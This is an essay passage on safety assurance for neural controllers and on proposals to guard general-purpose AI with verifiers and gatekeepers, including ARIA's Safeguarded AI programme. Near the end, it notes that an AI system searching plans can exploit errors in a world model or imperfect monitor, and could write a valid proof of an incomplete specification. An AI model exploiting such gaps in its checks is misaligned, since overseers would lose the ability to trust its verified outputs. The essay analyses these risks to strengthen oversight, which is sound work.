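In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues worked out how a neural flight controller with a safeguard could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their safeguard is a filter built from control barrier functions, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible.

The criteria rest on an inference that nobody wrote down. If engineers have verified the controller and the vehicle, they may conclude that the aircraft is safe. Rowanhill and colleagues add the safeguard to this inference, so that engineers can verify less about the other two:

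*C* and *V*, therefore *P*

becomes

*C*′ and *R* and *V*′, therefore *P*.

*P* stands for the safety properties of the aircraft. *C* and *V* are what engineers must verify about the controller and the vehicle, *C*′ and *V*′ are simpler versions of these, and *R* is what they must verify about the safeguard. The "therefore" is inductive, meaning the premises support the conclusion without making it certain.

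They examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 concerns evaluating software to ensure it doesn't contribute to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the system. They wrote an assurance argument for these criteria, and its top claim is that the network and the filter together are safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. "Safe" means that if the aircraft carries out the filter's command correctly, it stays within a set of limits now and for as long as the system is in control.

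The top claim depends on several narrower ones:

- Every command from the network passes through the filter, which outputs only commands that respect the limits.
- A reliable algorithm can find such a command in time.
- Each limit has a correct barrier function, and the algorithm can satisfy all of them together.
- The developers have eliminated faults in the implementation.

The third claim deals with the rover that has a drop in front and a truck behind, where it is easy to respect either limit alone but not both at once. Tests of typical scenarios and edge cases also support the top claim, but Rowanhill and colleagues consider them insufficient without the theory.

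The table shows some of the evidence they list for the barrier functions. The last column applies each claim to the rover near the drop.

| Claim | Evidence | For the rover |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is the right one | Specification, peer review, sign-off by the authority | Never pass the edge |
| The model of motion is good enough | Analysis, more detailed simulation, checks on that simulation | The brakes slow it at 2 m/s² |
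| The limits on disturbances are good enough | Table of limits, standards and literature, expert review | A slope adds at most 0.2 m/s² |
| The mathematics is correct | Derivation, peer and expert review | *h* = 4*d* − *v*² |

Loose ground makes the claim about the model of motion false but does not affect the derivation. A more detailed simulation would reveal the problem only if it included loose ground, so the reviewers would need to ask where the figure of 2 m/s² came from.

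The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in the paper's summary add up to 55. Eleven are mathematical, and 13 concern the inputs or results of simulations. Only one comes under performance analysis and testing, which is a weakness because when a hostile pilot tested a safeguard on the X-62A, the aircraft briefly exceeded its *g*-force limit in a way that the safeguard's model had not predicted. The argument also requires evidence that the aircraft follows commands closely enough, but in the published list this evidence comes from simulation.

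The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. A filter that keeps an aircraft out of forbidden airspace doesn't stop the network from wasting fuel. Rowanhill and colleagues ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, on systems and control behaviour. They worked with an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, so they produced a list of evidence to collect. They don't report that any authority has accepted it.

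Here, the list of limits comes from a hazard analysis. A companion study, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, looks for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The system may give the command in the wrong situation, fail to give it when needed, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car, as the Cruise robotaxi did, is a command in the wrong situation. If nobody thinks of that situation during the analysis, no limit will cover it, and the pedestrian will be unprotected even if the rest of the argument has no flaws.

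### Cases that change during operation

Developers normally finish an assurance case before the system enters service, but software keeps re-evaluating a *dynamic assurance case* in operation.

Suppose the assurance case for a taxiing aircraft shows a 99.9% chance of staying on the runway for the next ten seconds, provided that the camera images resemble the training images. If a monitor estimates a 99% chance that they do, the case supports an overall probability of at least 0.99 × 0.999, or about 98.9%. If fog then lowers the monitor's estimate to 50%, the supported probability falls to about 50%. The aircraft stops because this is below a threshold that the engineers set in advance, although continuing might have been safe.

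*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* develops roughly this kind of probability for a taxiing aircraft and describes how it could guide decisions during operation. But the result depends on the monitor. If the monitor can't recognise fog, the probability in the assurance case will stay at 98.9% when the aircraft enters it.

To test a dynamic case properly, engineers would have to compare its confidence with how often the aircraft leaves the runway. When the confidence is 99.9%, that should happen about once in a thousand times. By the 3/*n* bound, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials at that level of confidence, all without a failure, to support the figure. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a vehicle, though Cofer lists dynamic cases among the methods his company is developing under ANSR, DARPA's later programme.

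EASA's proposal contains a slower version of the same idea. Organisations would define performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records. They would retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. People, rather than software, would revise the argument. This process is too slow to protect an aircraft from fog that arrives in the next minute, but it lets an authority check each revision before it takes effect.

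### Two criticisms

Safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger.

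Rowanhill and colleagues partly answer this by observing that a conventional standard also rests on an argument for why its criteria are sufficient, though that argument is informal or unrecorded. A reviewer can challenge a written argument step by step, which is much harder to do with an unrecorded one. They also want experts and regulators to vet each assurance case, and developers to update it whenever somebody finds a flaw.

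Writing an argument down doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Their paper states that traditional verification needs hundreds of billions of hours of testing and cites Kalra and Paddock, whose figures are for miles driven by cars. The slip doesn't affect their argument, but a sympathetic reader could easily miss a similar one that did. A better protection is to pay somebody to break the system, as Cofer's team did with its badly trained networks, and to include both the failed and the successful attempts in the assurance case.

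The other criticism is that nobody can demonstrate that data are complete. If developers describe an operating domain by ten conditions and divide each into five ranges, they get about 9.8 million combinations. Even a dataset with an example of every combination would cover only the listed conditions. Torfah and colleagues' first monitor had no information about skid marks, and no amount of data about weather and time of day would have supplied it.

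This objection has good answers for systems with a few numerical inputs. Besides testing on a very fine grid, Cofer suggests rounding each input to the nearest value in the training data. The network then never receives an input between its training examples, so how well it generalises hardly matters. It is little more than a compressed table, which is enough for ACAS Xu.

Neither method works for camera images. EASA's MLEAP project studied how to assess whether data are complete and representative, but a method can assess data only against a stated domain. Developers can narrow the domain, for example to one runway in dry weather, and have the system check that it is still within those limits. For conditions that nobody listed, they have to rely on a safeguard that doesn't use the images. That safeguard also needs a complete list of hazards, but for a taxiing aircraft the list is far shorter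 than a list of everything a camera might see.

### Standards for road vehicles

Road-vehicle standards centre on the assurance case. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case and provides long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a required crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Like the aviation drafts, it covers the data and the development of the learned component, and also calls for an argument that the result is safe.

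Aviation and road vehicles differ more in who has to accept the argument. An aviation authority approves an aircraft design before it enters service. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and federal law doesn't require them to follow UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. A robotaxi company can therefore start carrying passengers without first getting a federal regulator to accept its safety case, although some states require their own permits.

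## Whether the approach extends to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models that answer questions and write software, can affect the world in far more ways than a taxiing aircraft can. Some researchers still want to safeguard them in the same way, with a checked component that can overrule an untrusted one. So far they have produced mostly arguments and some early tools.

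### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. Three parts produce it:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

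Engineers who build safeguards for vehicles already use versions of all three. The table compares the rover near the drop with an imagined AI system that schedules power stations.

| Part | Rover near the drop | AI system that schedules power stations |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for speed, distance and braking | Equations for power flow, with a range of possible demand and breakdowns |
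| Safety specification | Never pass the edge | No power line carries more than its limit |
| Verifier | The monitor, with the proof behind it | A program that checks each proposed schedule |
| Backup | Braking | A schedule from a conventional program |

The specification corresponds to the constraint set. The verifier still has to find something like the recoverable set, because a schedule can respect every limit at noon and still make an overload at one o'clock unavoidable. As in Simplex, the AI system can remain a black box if the verifier approves each output.

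Dalrymple and colleagues include a backup because nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They also suggest monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong.

Their standard for a guarantee is high. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three levels as strong. Improvised testing is at level 1, and an automated search for failures like VerifAI's would be at about level 4. At level 8 the verifier must measure how much it has left uncovered, and at level 9 it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They also rank world models, and a learned simulator that nobody can inspect comes near the bottom, so the image generator in the taxiing proofs would probably rank low.

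### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple also led a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. He hoped to give AI the kind of safety assurances that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA, 2024).

The original plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, which would let an AI system's output through only after verification. ARIA wanted to try it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022–23, so even a small improvement could pay for the programme.

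In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but decided that rapid progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper controls only the systems that go through it, so if anyone can obtain an equally capable system without one, a demonstration on the power grid does much less to reduce the wider danger.

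Nora Ammann then took over as director. Her revised plan for the programme, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, and starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for connections that control power grids and water systems. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, is a good precedent because its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify together.

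Published progress is mainly in theory and preparation. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, and two of the researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability arguments for the parts of a system. Among the applications, ARIA highlights SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply chain and identified promising uses. In its account of SAILS, ARIA doesn't mention a guarantee for any system in use. Late in 2026, ARIA was inviting more teams to build verified security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result. It had not yet announced the winners of the previous call.

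ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) presents the change of direction as a way to strengthen the foundations for future approaches. The change also cancelled the larger physical demonstrations before they could produce results. The cancellation isn't evidence that a gatekeeper would fail on a power grid, but ARIA hasn't shown that one would work there. The programme ends in late 2027.

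### Foundation models in physical systems

Some cars, drones and robots now contain *foundation models*, large models trained on broad collections of text, images and other data. In October, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for such machines in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

They want foundation models to help engineers write specifications and tests. An existing system called TARGET does this for traffic rules:

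1. A foundation model translates a rule from ordinary language into a compact formal language.
2. A conventional program checks that the translation is valid in that language.
3. Another program finds a suitable route and fills in the remaining details.
4. A simulator runs the scenario, which tests whether the driving system obeys the rule.

A related system, SAFE, starts from accident reports, including sketches of the road, and turns them into simulated crashes.

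Conventional programs can detect a badly formed rule or one that contradicts another, but they can't check whether the translation captures the rule's purpose. "Keep a safe distance" might become a two-second gap, which is consistent with the other rules but far too short on ice. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and include human review among the checks.

A foundation model may also help choose what the vehicle does. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer around the model because design and testing cannot anticipate every situation. They consider full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". The layer's fallback might be emergency braking for a car or a safe hover for a drone.

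This layer can still fail if the perception system leaves out an obstacle, like the parked truck in the earlier example. Zheng and colleagues want each item in the scene description to include its uncertainty and source, and components to report "unknown" when they can't determine the answer. This should help when the model's confidence is low, but not when it misses a person with high confidence. A separate lidar check, as in Perception Simplex, would probably give better protection in that case.

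The research agenda would begin with tasks where an independent program can check the foundation model's answer. The next step would be to combine the evidence for a whole vehicle, and the last would be to verify foundation models directly. Because the agenda is a plan for research, it doesn't include a test of the whole design.

### Modelling people and institutions

While a braking rover needs a model of its brakes and the ground, a general-purpose system may need a model of its users, or even of an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest listing what a person might do without predicting which of these the person will choose. The verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case.

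This can work, but the car may have to drive slowly. Suppose a pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path might run into that path at 3 m/s at any moment. She would reach it in two thirds of a second. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it is guaranteed to either stop in time or get past her only at speeds up to about 6.7 m/s (15 mph), ignoring delays and the car's length. If she is 1 metre away, the limit is half that. For the car to go faster past a busy pavement, engineers have to assume that people rarely run into the road, which makes the guarantee statistical.

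For pedestrians, the disagreement is largely about how much speed a car should give up for a stronger guarantee. It is closer to a disagreement of principle for governments and financial markets, because nobody knows how to write a list of their possible reactions that is complete and still short enough to be useful. A verifier can approve very few actions if its model has to allow for almost any reaction.

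Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need good predictions, so good enough world models must be possible. This is not very convincing, because a system could do harm with a model that is accurate for only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's own model might also be impossible for people to read.

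Proponents argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and an adequate guarantee may be unavailable for some systems.

### Defining harm

"Never harm anyone" is harder to write as an inequality than "never pass the edge." Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simple substitute for the rule can also fail when a system optimizes heavily to satisfy it. For example, a system that must keep complaints low might make it difficult to complain.

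One reply is to specify something narrower. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even if they can't define what every pedestrian looks like in a photograph. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These machines could be very useful, although the proof would not cover any dangerous sequence the specification left out.

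Another reply is to limit how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is one form of specification Ammann wants to allow. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die without treatment and 4% die with it. A rule against recommending anything with more than a 1% risk of death would forbid the treatment, while a comparison with doing nothing would allow it. But the treatment might kill a few people who would have recovered without it. Whether the lives saved justify those deaths is a moral question that can't be resolved with a faster verifier. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over such choices, which may make a specification more legitimate but won't make everyone agree with it.

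### Text has no brakes

A vehicle's monitor checks repeatedly, so if a rover has gone slightly too fast, the fallback can still brake after the next check. A chatbot can't take back bad advice once it has sent it, and the reader may act on it weeks later. The verifier would therefore have to assess the text's whole effect before the chatbot sends it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that this would require a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. They consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Engineers would then not have to model every reader, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult when the network is a black box. The system's beliefs could also be mistaken, in which case it could still give harmful advice.

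Open-ended conversation seems to lack a fallback that is safe in every case, and making proofs easier to produce wouldn't provide one. Refusing to answer is often a good fallback, but it could be the most dangerous response when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

The objection is much weaker for text with a precise meaning, such as computer code. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, a newer programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and have none of the listed security flaws. If the verifier rejects the translation, the operator can keep using the old program. Engineers still have to decide which old behaviour to preserve, since a perfect copy would reproduce the flaws. For code, the main obstacle is the effort of writing specifications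 and proofs.

### When the world model is wrong

A scheduling system, like the rover on loose ground, can fail despite a valid proof if its world model leaves out a weak power line. No verifier can rule out errors in the world model, but engineers can try to keep them small and estimate their effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

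(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. By the 3/*n* bound, supporting that value of ε with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent steps without a model error.

They also suggest letting a system run only for a limited time before engineers verify it again. This helps if the engineers use each pause to compare the model's predictions with what happened and correct the model. Dividing 1,000 steps into ten runs of 100 doesn't reduce the total risk by itself.

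The formula also underestimates the risk if engineers measure ε on ordinary plans and the AI system then searches for unusual ones. Suppose the model is wrong about one schedule in a thousand because it underestimates how hot a certain power line gets. Schedules that overload the line will look cheap and safe. A system that searches for the cheapest schedule may choose one of them nearly every time, even though they are rare. A planner that keeps proposing plans until an imperfect monitor accepts one raises the risk in a similar way.

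Models are easier to check in narrow domains. Engineers can measure the temperature of a power line and switch to a conventional schedule when the measurements disagree with the model. They have no comparable instrument for checking a model of how a whole society will react to a new technology.

### Who writes the proofs

Proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of specialist work, which grows quickly with the size of the system. AI assistance is a strong reply to this objection, which is almost entirely about the amount of work. The AI system writing a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a separate program can check every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

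AI systems are getting better at the programming side of this work. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. This is evidence only about writing software, which is easier to test than a proof that covers every possible input.

A checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it might specify that the rover never drives forwards over the edge, and leave out reversing. So as proofs become easier to produce, people have to spend more of their effort reading specifications and assumptions. Ammann's programme funds tools to help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A security engineer could probably review the specification of a small firewall this way, but it is much harder to see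 who could review one for a system that advises millions of people on anything they ask.
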